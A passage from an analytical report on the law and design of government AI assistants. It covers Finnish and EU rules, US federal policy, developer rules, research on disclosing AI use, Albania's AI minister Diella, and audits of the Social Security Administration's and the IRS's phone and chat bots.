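The bill would replace the two conditions about checking content and language in advance with a new section, 6 b, on how an agency manages its assistant. Before launch, the agency would have to take steps to ensure that the advice meets legal requirements. It would have to assess how likely the assistant is to give wrong or incomplete information, how this would affect people, and whether the assistant could discriminate. It would then have to monitor the advice and promptly correct any error that could endanger someone's legal rights. The agency would also have to document its main measures and name the people responsible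 for them. Employees who do this work without being civil servants would face the same criminal liability as officials, except that a court could not remove them from office.

The government goes further in its explanatory notes than in the sections themselves. According to the notes, agencies must tell people how the assistant works and what its limits are. An agency can also stop the assistant from answering questions outside the subjects it was tested on, or when it has too little information for a precise answer. Declining to answer for lack of good grounds, and saying so, is called abstention. Abstention appears in the notes only as an example of a safeguard, so an agency could probably leave it out and still comply.

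Under the bill, people would keep the right to know they are dealing with automation and to save the conversation. At present, an agency must let a chatbot's users contact a person to continue their business. The bill would instead require it to offer human advice to its customers in general. The government calls this a broader duty, but someone stuck in a chat would join the same queue as everyone else, and the agency would not have to pass the conversation on. Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (2026), Finland's licensing and supervision agency, had supported a right to move from the assistant to a human adviser.

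Estonia considered a stronger right in a 2022 bill, which would have let people applying for something, or thinking of applying, deal with an official instead of a chatbot. Agencies would have had to tell them about this choice. The bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term, and a new draft from December 2025 does not mention chatbots.

The Finnish government wanted its changes to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible afterwards. It is unclear whether parliament has approved them, but the planned date means the 2023 conditions still apply. Even if the law changes, existing bots could stay under the old conditions until an agency altered the bots significantly, for example by moving to a different system.

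### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

The government received 75 statements on an earlier draft of the bill. The Ministry of Justice considered the change far more fundamental than the technical wording suggested. It thought Finland would be giving up human control over official advice and accepting that some of the advice would be wrong. The ministry thought AI could help people get more precise answers, but that the draft focused on the benefits and identified no negative effects on the people using the service.

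*Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6 a §:n muuttamisesta (tekoäly neuvonnassa)* (2026), a statement from the Parliamentary Ombudsman's office (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia), made a similar criticism. The Deputy Ombudsman, Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, agreed that Finland needed rules for this kind of advice, but she could not tell from the draft what an agency would have to do to fulfil its duties. One passage implied that an agency could satisfy the duty to manage risks just by choosing technology it judged to be risk-free. She also warned that advice must remain available, and equally good, for people who do not use the assistant.

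Both statements focused on liability. Finland's Constitutional Law Committee, which examines bills for parliament, had ruled in 2019 that officials' responsibility for automated decisions must be real. It rejected as artificial an arrangement that made an agency's director general responsible. Automated decisions in Finland now follow rules that officials write and approve beforehand, so an error can be traced to a rule. A language model's errors can't be traced this way. The Ministry of Justice pointed out that an official would therefore be liable for managing the risks badly, not for the wrong answer itself.

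The Deputy Ombudsman then asked what would happen if an AI gave a wrong answer and nobody had been negligent. Advice is not a decision, so the person could not appeal. She expected the main options to be a complaint to the authorities or to the Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who oversee the legality of official action. In Finland, someone in the new mother's position could therefore complain but might not recover the money.

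The government made the bill more specific after the consultation. The draft would have required agencies to manage risks to people's legal rights and equal treatment. The bill instead requires them to assess likely errors and possible discrimination, and to correct serious problems promptly. The government also withdrew a proposal to let agencies skip the notice about automation where the automation was obvious. The Ministry of Justice had opposed the proposal because people's knowledge and digital skills vary so much.

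Helsinki and the tax administration thought the draft duties were suitably general and did not want them tightened. The city of Turku found it harsh to place responsibility on named individuals and wanted the system's supplier to share it.

The final version of the bill seems to me to handle liability reasonably. It is fair to hold an official responsible for failing to test an assistant or for ignoring complaints, but hardly for one unforeseeable sentence among millions. The bill handles remedies less well. It gives misled people no new way to get redress, and an agency that corrects an error does not have to trace the people who have already received it. The bill also sets no maximum error rate and does not require agencies to publish their assessments, so the protection depends on how well each agency judges its own assistant.

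### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be clearly told, by the time of their first interaction, that they are interacting directly with an AI system. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *More transparency now required when AI is used* (2026), guidance from Traficom, the Finnish agency that supervises the duty.

The duty falls on the system's provider, not the organisation that uses it, but a public body can be both. An agency becomes a provider if it develops an assistant, has one developed for its own use, or puts one into service under its own name. Many agencies with branded assistants will therefore have the duty themselves.

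No notice is necessary where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and attentive person. The Finnish Government concluded from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 that this exception would probably never cover advice from a public body. The Finnish rule is still wider than the EU rule in one respect, because it covers any automated service that exchanges messages with people. A simple scripted bot may not count as AI under the EU definition, which requires the system to infer how to produce its output.

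The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, including public authorities' use of AI to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. It also covers some uses in education, policing and migration. Taxation, customs, population registers and business permits are not on the list, so usually only the duty of disclosure will apply to a tax assistant.

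Article 6 exempts an assistant used in a listed field from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Finnish Government thinks advice could sometimes be exempt, depending on the subject, the level of detail, and what the agency stores and later does with the information. An assistant that explains the general conditions for a housing benefit is probably exempt. One that asks about someone's income and tells them whether they qualify is harder to exempt, and the exemption never covers a system that profiles people for a listed purpose.

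An agency that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight, make sure the input data are relevant and representative, and register its use. Before launch, it must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, identify who could be harmed, and set out what it would do about that harm. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people, the agency must tell them.

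These high-risk duties do not yet apply to benefit systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU lawmakers moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which may include some health assistants, has until 2 August 2028.

### When advice counts as a decision

Data protection law may already protect some people whom the right to appeal does not cover. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for consent, for contracts, and for decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. A public body can normally rely only on the last.

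The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, automatically calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. Banks formally made the lending decisions, but they almost always refused people with low scores. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision. Finland's deputy data protection ombudsman took a similar approach to tools that selected patients for health staff to examine more closely. Nobody would look further at the patients a tool passed over, so its output could amount to a decision.

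The Finnish Government recognises that advice can work in the same way. An assistant may act as a gatekeeper if its assessment affects whether someone tries to use a service or can access it. Its advice may also lead someone not to claim a benefit they are entitled to, with serious financial consequences. An agency may not use an assistant to give advice that amounts to an automated decision under Article 22 unless a law authorises it, and HE 106/2026 does not.

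This partly recognises the new mother's problem, but probably wouldn't help her. Article 22 concerns the processing of personal data, and GOV.UK Chat answers general questions without access to anyone's records. A similar Finnish assistant could mislead her about the rules without making an automated decision about her. The risk grows when an assistant reads a person's file and tells her how the rules apply to her, which some people in the GOV.UK Chat pilots wanted. Several Finnish bodies complained in the consultation that agencies would struggle to know when they had crossed the line.

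A country can authorise more automation by law. Austria's National Council voted on 23 September 2026 to create a legal basis for chatbots that help people file applications, for fully automated decisions, and for benefits paid without an application. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) mentions family allowance without an application as one model for the change. Automatic payment would do more than any rule about chatbots to protect a new mother from bad advice about claiming a benefit, at least where the agency already has the information it needs.

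### American federal rules

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The main requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and arrange human oversight. They also had to give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

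These requirements probably don't cover an assistant that only provides information, because its answers are not the basis of an official decision. America.gov would fall outside them in its present form, but they could apply once it handles applications and renewals, as its makers plan from 2027. The tax service's voice bot is already closer to being covered, since a payment plan has financial consequences for the caller.

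The 2025 memo requires less openness than the one it replaced. In 2024, the Biden administration told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and to let people choose a human instead where practicable. The 2025 memo's minimum practices include neither duty, and it has no general requirement that government chatbots identify themselves as chatbots.

A presidential order of July 2025 comes closer to a rule about the limits of an assistant's knowledge. It told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and that acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. But this is a condition for purchasing a model, so an agency could buy one that meets it and then instruct the assistant to sound certain.

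### Rules from the model developers

Some developers publish rules for how their models should treat users, and these rules apply even when the organisation deploying the model would prefer otherwise. Anthropic sets out its rules in a document it calls a constitution, which it uses to train Claude. In the constitution, an organisation that builds a service on Claude is an "operator", so GDS is the operator of GOV.UK Chat.

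Under the January 2026 version, an operator can restrict Claude to certain subjects, give it another name and personality, and have it keep its instructions confidential. GDS's instruction to answer only from government guidance is one such restriction. But an operator may not turn Claude against its users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell people what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human, or deny being an AI to somebody who sincerely asks. It should also refuse to manipulate users against their interests or take part in illegal discrimination against them.

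OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by who gave them and lets a deploying organisation change some rules but not others. In the version of February 2025, honesty towards the user was a default that the organisation could override. The model had to admit to being a bot when asked, unless the user or the organisation had explicitly told it to play a human character. An agency's freedom to disguise its assistant could therefore depend on whose model it uses. This should make little difference in the EU, because Article 50 requires disclosure anyway, but American federal agencies have no equivalent general duty.

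These documents are not laws, so citizens cannot enforce them. Developers train models to follow them, but the models do not always do so. A developer can also revise its rules or make exceptions. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and leaves room for specialised ones that do not fully fit it, which could matter if a government orders its own version. America.gov reportedly runs on Grok and Gemini, so neither document applies to it. Scripted bots are also outside the scope of both documents.

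Still, the developers have written down that an assistant should say what it cannot help with, a norm that the Finnish conditions and Article 50 omit. A Finnish agency could meet all six conditions of section 6 a with a bot that answered every difficult question with an irrelevant reply from its approved list.

| Norm | Who requires it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with a machine | Finland, section 6 a; EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, with an exception in the EU rule where it is obvious |
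| Do not deny being an AI when sincerely asked | Anthropic; OpenAI (2025 version), unless told to play a human | Not legally; depends on training |
| Check content in advance | Finland, section 6 a | Yes, but the 2026 bill would end it |
| Assess likely errors before launch, then monitor and correct | Finland's 2026 bill | Only if it becomes law |
| Offer contact with a person | Finland, section 6 a | Yes, but not immediately |
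| Let people save the conversation | Finland, section 6 a | Yes |
| Assess effects on rights and arrange human oversight | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | From December 2027 for benefit systems |
| Make no significant decision by automation alone without legal authority | GDPR, Article 22 | Yes |
| Offer human review and appeal | US memorandum M-25-21, for high-impact AI | On federal agencies, with waivers |
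| Say what the assistant cannot help with | Anthropic | Not legally; depends on training |

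## Should the assistant say it is an AI, and what else should it disclose?

Finnish law and the EU's AI Act both require agencies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. That alone would not help the new mother much, because she also needs to know which public body is answering her, what the assistant can see and do, and what happens to the conversation afterwards. An agency can disclose any one of these without disclosing the others.

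### What each disclosure is for

People need to know that software wrote an answer so they can judge how far to trust it. An official who explains a rule fluently has usually dealt with it before, but a language model writes just as fluently about a rule it has got wrong. People also need to know that no member of staff is reading their messages. If a man tells a benefit office's chatbot that he has no food for the weekend and thinks a clerk is reading, he may wait for help that nobody is arranging.

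If the assistant names the public body that runs it, people can tell whose answer they are getting, where to complain and which body they have informed. It is easy to be mistaken about the last of these. For example, a woman who tells GOV.UK Chat that her baby has been born may think she has notified the tax authority, which pays Child Benefit. She has not, because GDS runs the chat. Naming the body also gives some protection against fraud, but only if people can check the name, because a fraudster can copy an official crest.

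People need to know whether an assistant can see their records. If an official with a new mother's file open tells her "you can claim Child Benefit", she can take it as a judgement about her own case. If an assistant that cannot see her file says the same thing, it is a general statement, and conditions apply. Once she knows this, she can look up the conditions or ring someone who has her records. When an assistant can carry out tasks, people also need to know whether it has done anything. Someone who believes she has applied, when she has only asked how to apply, may miss the deadline.

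What people can safely type depends on who can see the conversation. A man with undeclared earnings may want to find out how to declare them before he gives the tax authority his name. A woman who shares a phone with her husband needs to know whether the chat stays on the screen. In the Estonian survey, Alishani and Homburg found that privacy concerns were related to people's willingness to use a chatbot for a service, such as booking an appointment, but not to their willingness to use one for information. A privacy notice therefore probably matters most when an assistant starts to provide services.

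The Government Digital Service (GDS) has shortened its introduction to GOV.UK Chat. In a March 2026 reply to a reader's comment, Sam Dub, the chatbot's lead product manager, wrote that the app version had only three key messages. They state Chat's purpose and scope, encourage users to double-check answers, and explain how GDS uses conversation data. The app makes it fairly clear that the government is behind the service. The message about checking answers is more an instruction than a disclosure.

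Three messages is a sensible number, since few people read a long introduction when they have a question. But a statement of scope may not tell people that Chat has no access to their files. An introduction also comes too early for some disclosures. The best time to tell the new mother that Chat cannot see her claim is when she asks whether it has arrived. GDS could test the introduction by asking people afterwards whether they think Chat had any information about their case, and whether they think they told any department anything.

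### The penalty for admitting it

The case against disclosure rests on experiments in which people thought less of work, or of the person behind it, after learning that AI was involved. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 of them with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust in a professor dropped by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

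Trust still fell when the disclosure was softened to say that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell among people who often used AI themselves. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the researchers' own article from the University of Arizona, adds that a positive view of technology reduced the effect slightly.

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak studied something closer to a conversation in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). They asked people to describe a complicated situation in their own lives, then gave them a reply written by either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers also varied the stated source, so some people believed a person had written Bing Chat's reply and others believed Bing Chat had written a person's reply. 456 people rated their replies.

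Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than replies by humans did, averaging 5.74 against 5.17 on a seven-point scale. But people who believed that their reply came from AI averaged 5.13, about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49) below the 5.81 of those who believed that it came from a person. These figures come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that re-analyses the original data. The AI label lowered the score by about the same amount whether AI or a person had written the reply. The label had a larger effect on how connected people felt to the writer, which averaged 3.94 with the AI label and 4.88 with the human one.

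So the gain from the AI's wording and the loss from its label roughly cancelled out, as Wakslak said in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*. The loss from the label was smaller among people who liked AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes the same result more usefully for an agency, saying that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were true. However, the humans were untrained participants, and a good benefits adviser might do better.

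Labels can also make people doubt the content. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They found the advice less reliable (d = 0.28) and less empathic (d = 0.27) with the "AI" label than with the "human" one, but just as easy to understand. Advice labelled "human + AI" scored no better than advice labelled "AI".

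Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, offer a possible reason. In two experiments with 4,976 people in America and Britain, labeling news headlines "AI-generated" lowered their perceived accuracy, even when the headlines were true or written by people. Readers assumed that AI had written the headlines entirely, so a vague label may itself mislead people. But more detail won't necessarily help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), another study of news, found a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted articles, although not every disclosure lowered trust.

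It is unclear how much of this applies to a public-service assistant, because people expect the professor, the designer and the journalist to do the work themselves. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the penalty to this expectation. People who learned of the AI use saw the person's way of working as less typical, then the person as less committed to the job, and then the work as less authentic. A chatbot that says it is an AI is not avoiding work that people expected it to do, but the agency using it might seem to be, particularly to someone who has been trying for a week to reach a person.

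In the experiments, people who received no disclosure generally had no reason to suspect AI. Someone who opens a chat window on a tax website at midnight probably suspects it already, so a notice tells her little new, and the penalty for disclosing should be smaller. An agency would need to test the same working government chatbot with and without a notice, and none of these experiments did that.

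### May an agency keep quiet?

If the penalty does carry over to public services, an opponent of disclosure could argue that the notice does harm and seems to benefit nobody. An anxious caller receives the same words either way, but she feels less heard if she learns that software produced them.

But she does lose something by not knowing. She may take a fluent answer as a sign of experience, or believe that she has told an official about her situation. People also seem to care whether a human is replying, apart from how good the reply is. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this preference in the case of empathy. An agency that disguises its chatbot overrides the preference, whether or not it is wise.

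In 1795, Immanuel Kant argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can work only while it stays secret. This test suits public bodies well. Disguising a chatbot as a human adviser fails the test, because the disguise stops working once the agency announces it. Using software to sort the post passes, because it still works when people know about it. The test therefore rules out gaining trust through people's mistaken belief that they are talking to an official, but it does not require an agency to announce every use of AI in every letter.

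Concealment also has a practical problem, even for an agency that cares only about being trusted. Schilke told Ober that trust drops furthest when a third party exposes the use of AI. Let *d* be the trust that an agency loses by disclosing, *e* the larger amount it loses by exposure, and *p* the chance of exposure. Concealment preserves more trust only if *p* × *e* is less than *d*. If *e* is one and a half times *d*, *p* must be below two thirds. A freelance designer might expect to stay below that. An agency that holds thousands of conversations a day, buys its software under public contracts and employs staff who talk to journalists should expect that, over a few years, *p* will be close to one. Exposure would also reach everyone at once, including people who never used the assistant.

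The penalty experiments measure a first reaction, usually to a stranger or an imagined person. They show that an agency should expect some people to be put off when it introduces an assistant, but not how people will react by the tenth conversation, when they have their own experience to go on. Schilke and Reimann consider it an open question whether the penalty will fade. Their follow-up gives some reason to expect that part of it will, since AI becomes more typical as more people use it, though the suspicion that someone is avoiding effort may last longer.

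Disclosure also helps people who deal with an agency repeatedly, a benefit that a single experiment cannot capture. Suppose a man gets three good answers about his pension from an assistant and a bad one from a clerk. If he knows which answers came from which, he can better judge how far to rely on each next time. If the agency attributes all the answers to "our team", he can only trust or distrust the agency as a whole, and he can't give the assistant credit for its good answers.

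### Names, faces and sympathy

An agency can disclose that its assistant is an AI and still give the impression that users are talking to a person, for example by putting "automated service" in small grey letters beneath a photograph, a first name and a job title.

Human names do not reliably please people. According to GovTech's *Quiz*, customers in an experiment preferred chatbots with bland names such as "Customer Service Chatbot" to ones with human names. Scott Schanke, a professor of IT management, thought that customers worked out that they were not dealing with a human and might feel deceived. But jokes, and delays that imitated a person typing, did increase successful transactions. A shop may find that useful, but an agency that added delays would be making people wait only to make its software seem more human.

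Studies of government chatbots in China suggest that people want a chatbot to be warm more than they want it to have a character. In *Citizen preferences and government chatbot social characteristics*, 371 people chose between conversations in which the chatbot behaved differently. Emotional intelligence influenced their choices most, followed by proactivity. A consistent identity had the third-largest effect, but it made people less likely to choose a chatbot. Conscientiousness had the smallest effect of the four. Participants chose between designs and did not judge whether the chatbots' answers were correct.

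In an online experiment with 297 people, *Building citizen trust to enhance satisfaction* found that a chatbot's expressions of empathy raised both affective trust (a feeling of being in good hands) and cognitive trust (a belief that the chatbot is competent and reliable). The size of the effect depended on people's experience with chatbots and on how human-like the chatbot's identity was. The increase in cognitive trust is a problem because a chatbot's empathy is no evidence that the information it gives, such as a deadline, is correct. People in distress have the most to lose if they treat it as evidence.

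An assistant can be kind without pretending to be a person. It can say "Losing a job is hard, and you have until Friday to claim," which is considerate, gives the person a deadline she can act on, and is true if the date is right. If it says "I know how you feel," it claims an experience that nobody has good reason to think it has had.

Giving an assistant the identity of a civil servant misleads people more seriously than giving it a first name. A rank or a uniform suggests that the speaker can settle a case, has a duty of confidentiality and will be held accountable for mistakes. A chatbot cannot be held accountable as an official can, so an agency that calls its assistant "Officer" implies a safeguard that does not exist.

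### Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella is an extreme example of an official persona. The country's information society agency built it as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later raised it to ministerial rank (Pérez, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, 2026). The appointment, in September 2025, gave Diella responsibility for public procurement (澎湃新闻, *对话｜请人工智能反腐，这个国家用上“AI部长”能奏效吗？*, 2026). Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress.

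Members of parliament objected that a minister must be a citizen and a human being. GeenStijl's *Albanië, van harte! Premier*, a post on a mocking Dutch weblog, reports that the objections were said to have "hurt" Diella. This claim served to make a constitutional objection look like bad manners. In October 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, joked that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 AI children, intended for members of parliament.

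The public knows that Diella is an AI, so the government has fully met the most common disclosure rule. But the persona hides who is responsible. If a human minister steers a contract to a friend, parliament can question her, the prime minister can dismiss her and a prosecutor can charge her. Dismissing Diella would not punish it, and the people who choose its instructions and data would keep their jobs. Hasanaliaj (2026) therefore asks, in *Albania's AI Turn*, who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions.

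A year after the appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that investigators were examining the agency that developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays the work of a network of investigative journalists, adds that the investigation also concerns collaboration with a criminal group. These allegations about the agency do not show that Diella's own work was corrupt, but they do show that presenting an AI character as incorruptible gives the public little information about the people behind it.

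Rama defended Diella at the United Nations on 25 September 2026. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said Albania created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. He may be right about access, since a talking figure could help people who struggle with forms. But naming an official who can lose her job would do more for accountability.

### When a voice bot sounds human

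An AI notice is easier to miss on a phone call, where the caller hears it once, than in a web chat, where a label can stay on the screen throughout. Synthetic voices can now pause, breathe and hesitate convincingly, so a caller who misses the notice may get no later clue, and the agency can hardly argue that the use of AI was obvious.

A spoken notice can still be brief. "This is the tax office's automated assistant. It can't see your records. We keep a recording for ninety days. To reach a person, say 'adviser'." These 25 words take about ten seconds to say at an ordinary pace, and they cover everything the new mother needed to know, as well as how to reach a person. The bot should also answer truthfully whenever a caller asks if it is a person, and it should not play typing sounds. An agency could go further and choose a pleasant but recognisably artificial voice, so that a daughter who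 takes over the phone halfway through her father's call can tell what she is talking to.

### When AI drafts and an official signs

Many people will encounter AI in a letter or email signed with an official's name. Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI*, took 20 real exchanges between citizens and officials and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite both sides. They asked 231 citizens to read one of the original messages and rate six official replies to it, three original and three rewritten.

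People preferred the rewritten replies. After adjustment for differences in people's backgrounds, satisfaction was 0.34 points higher on a five-point scale, trust 0.27 points higher, feeling heard 0.24 points higher, and ease of understanding only 0.10 points higher. The model was instructed to make the replies more polite and empathetic and to offer reassurance where appropriate, so people were probably responding mainly to tone. The experiment included no AI label, so it measured how people respond to a more courteous reply when they think an official wrote it. An agency cannot cite it to show that people accept AI-written replies.

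*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* did vary disclosure. Participants were satisfied with 85.0% of AI-drafted replies to patients and 75.6% of human-drafted ones, and they preferred the AI drafts whether or not the researchers disclosed the author. This is encouraging for agencies that disclose their use of AI. But the penalty for "human + AI" medical advice is evidence to the contrary, so an agency should not assume that disclosure has no downside.

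A reader takes the signature on a reply to mean that a named official has considered the letter and stands by the answer, and whether that is true matters more than who typed the words. If the official has read the letter, checked the draft against the file and corrected it, a general notice that staff use AI to help write replies is probably enough. If the official approves forty drafts an hour without opening the files, the signature is misleading even with a line about AI assistance. Likewise, an expression of sympathy such as "I was sorry to read about your husband" should not go out under the name of someone who has not read about him.

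When AI has done more than improve a letter's wording, there is a case for saying so in the letter itself. If the software chose which rule to apply, the reader has reason to ask an official to review that choice, but she can do so only if she knows the software made it. The notice should say what both the software and the official did, for example "Software drafted this reply, and I checked it against your file", because readers who see only "AI-generated" may assume that no person was involved.

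### From bot to person and back

GDS is working on a way to connect GOV.UK Chat users with departmental staff inside the same interface. This is convenient, but the new mother would see messages from software and from an official in the same window. She may mistake a general statement by the assistant for the official's ruling on her case. After the official has left, she may keep explaining her problem without realizing that no human is reading.

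A notice at the start of the chat cannot prevent this, so the agency needs to mark every change of speaker, including the return to the assistant, and label each message so that the saved conversation shows who wrote what. The agency should also use the label on the official's messages to tell her what the official can see, since access to information changes with the speaker. If the official can open her file and the assistant cannot, she should save her question about the missing claim for the official.

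She should also know whether the official receives her own words or the assistant's summary. Zhang and Nie showed 229 civil servants messages from citizens, some original and some rewritten by GPT-4o, which was told to soften emotional and accusatory language. Officials rated the rewritten complaints as more polite (4.30 versus 3.73) but thought they called for less empathy (3.24 versus 3.50), although the drop in empathy was not statistically significant across all types of message. A tidy summary could therefore make a desperate person look calm. An agency can avoid this by passing on the original message with any summary, and by letting the person read and correct the summary before the official sees it.

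## When should the assistant hand over to a person?

The US Social Security Administration put a new voice bot on its national phone line in April 2025. The bot matches what a caller says to one of 74 common questions and gives the prepared answer. This is quick for someone asking how to replace a lost card. But a caller with any other question needs to be transferred to a member of staff, and some callers could not get the bot to transfer them.

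KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that John McGing called Social Security on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the agency might later reclaim. The bot kept giving him generic answers, pressing keys did nothing, and he reached a person only after the bot malfunctioned. The agency's former chief information officer said her team had worked on a similar bot under the previous administration, but had wanted to clean up the policy data behind it before using it.

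In June 2025, four senators sent the agency a letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2025). They mentioned a recording of a caller who repeatedly asks for a live agent without getting one, and reports of the bot hanging up before answering the question. They asked how the bot determined that it had answered.

AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, reports in *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* that callers can try to bypass the bot by saying "agent". AARP made about 25 test calls, and on some the bot confused retirement benefits with a separate benefit for people on low incomes. A legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia said that when a client asked whether the agency had processed a request, the bot talked about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. The lawyer also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

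Such stories cannot show how often the bot fails. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit the SSA Office of the Inspector General conducted at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, gives a fuller picture. It found that phone service improved in the fiscal year ending September 2025 and that the agency's published figures were accurate. Of about 94 million calls, automation handled 35 million and staff handled 33 million. About 25 million ended without service because callers hung up or missed a callback, the lines were full, or staff had not called back by the end of the day.

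In September, after the agency corrected how it counted calls, automation handled 1.6 million, AARP reports, about five times the earlier average of about 300,000 a month. A higher figure of almost 2.9 million calls a month overstated the rise from the year before, because until the spring of 2025 the agency counted the system's responses instead of calls. A caller who asked about a lost card and then about an office's address counted twice.

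The agency served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65% more than in fiscal 2024. These figures imply that it served about 41 million in 2024, of whom staff helped around 37 million. Staff helped 33 million in 2025, about 4 million fewer, so automation seems to account for the entire increase. The comparison is rough because the 2024 data came from an older phone system and the auditors did not check them.

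The agency also uses "served" broadly. It counts a call as abandoned within the automated system only if the caller gave no response and completed no task, so the client who heard about railroad pensions may well count as served.

The agency asks callers whether it solved their problem only if they spoke to an employee. Of those who replied, 87% said it had done so on first contact. People who heard only the bot can leave feedback on the agency's website, where it is mixed with comments on every other kind of service.

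### An hour that counts as zero

The agency mainly publicises its average speed of answer. If the estimated wait is over five minutes, a caller can hang up, keep her place in the queue and have staff ring her back. If she accepts the first offer of a callback, the agency records her wait as zero. The auditors reported callback times separately from the waits of people who stayed on the line.

| Average wait in minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
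|---|---|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Callers who stayed on hold | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Callers who took a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

Over the whole year, 72% of the callers whom staff helped took a callback. Suppose that September's callers divided in the same way. The average wait then depends on how the agency treats callbacks:

- published method: 0.72 × 0 + 0.28 × 19 ≈ 5 minutes
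- counting callbacks: 0.72 × 62 + 0.28 × 19 ≈ 50 minutes

The agency's actual figure for September was 7 minutes. September's mix may have differed, and the agency does count hold time when a caller turns down the first callback and accepts a later one.

Waiting an hour for the phone to ring is easier than spending an hour on hold, so the second figure overstates the inconvenience. But it is a better measure of how long people go without an answer. Neither figure includes callers who gave up. In September, these callers had waited an average of 22 minutes, longer than the average for callers who stayed on hold and got through.

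The agency's published average has since fallen further, to 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026 and 0.6 minutes for July 2026 alone, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). These may be real improvements, but the average would also stay low if nearly everyone who faced a long wait took the first callback, however long they waited for it.

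The baseline has also changed. In May, the Social Security Administration (2026) gave the fiscal 2024 average as 42 minutes, which the audit shows was the figure for the peak month. In August, the Social Security Administration (2026) gave the average as 34 minutes, and by October it was using 28.

Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, told lawmakers that the older wait statistics were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. That could happen, but the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2025), warned that people who expect a short wait and get a long one may hang up with their problem unsolved. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had advertised an average wait of 3 minutes that covered only 33 of its phone lines.

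The bot probably did less than extra staff to shorten the wait for a person. From April to June 2025, with the bot already in place, the average speed of answer fell from 16.7 to 13.3 minutes. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees to the national line each day, and the average fell to 7.5 minutes. According to CNN, the agency said every type of wait fell by at least half that month. The auditors credit both the staff changes and the new phone system, which can hold more calls and includes the bot.

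### Tax chats without a measure of success

The IRS also requires taxpayers to go through a scripted chatbot before they can chat live with an employee about a debt or a late return. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) found that the IRS had made the live chats permanent in June 2025 without performance measures for the chats or the chatbot. IRS officials had credited chatbots with reducing phone demand, but had no analysis to support the claim.

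The auditors counted 635,684 live chats in 2023 and 2024 and classified 54% of them as unresolved. In 40% of the unresolved chats, the taxpayer left before reaching an employee. In another 37%, someone left or lost the connection, and in 24%, the employee told the taxpayer to call the collection line.

The IRS does not count chats that people abandoned while waiting, which lowers the unresolved share to about 42%. However, it counts chats as "resolved or deflected" even when the employee sent the taxpayer to another part of the agency, so some of these successes may not have solved the taxpayer's problem.

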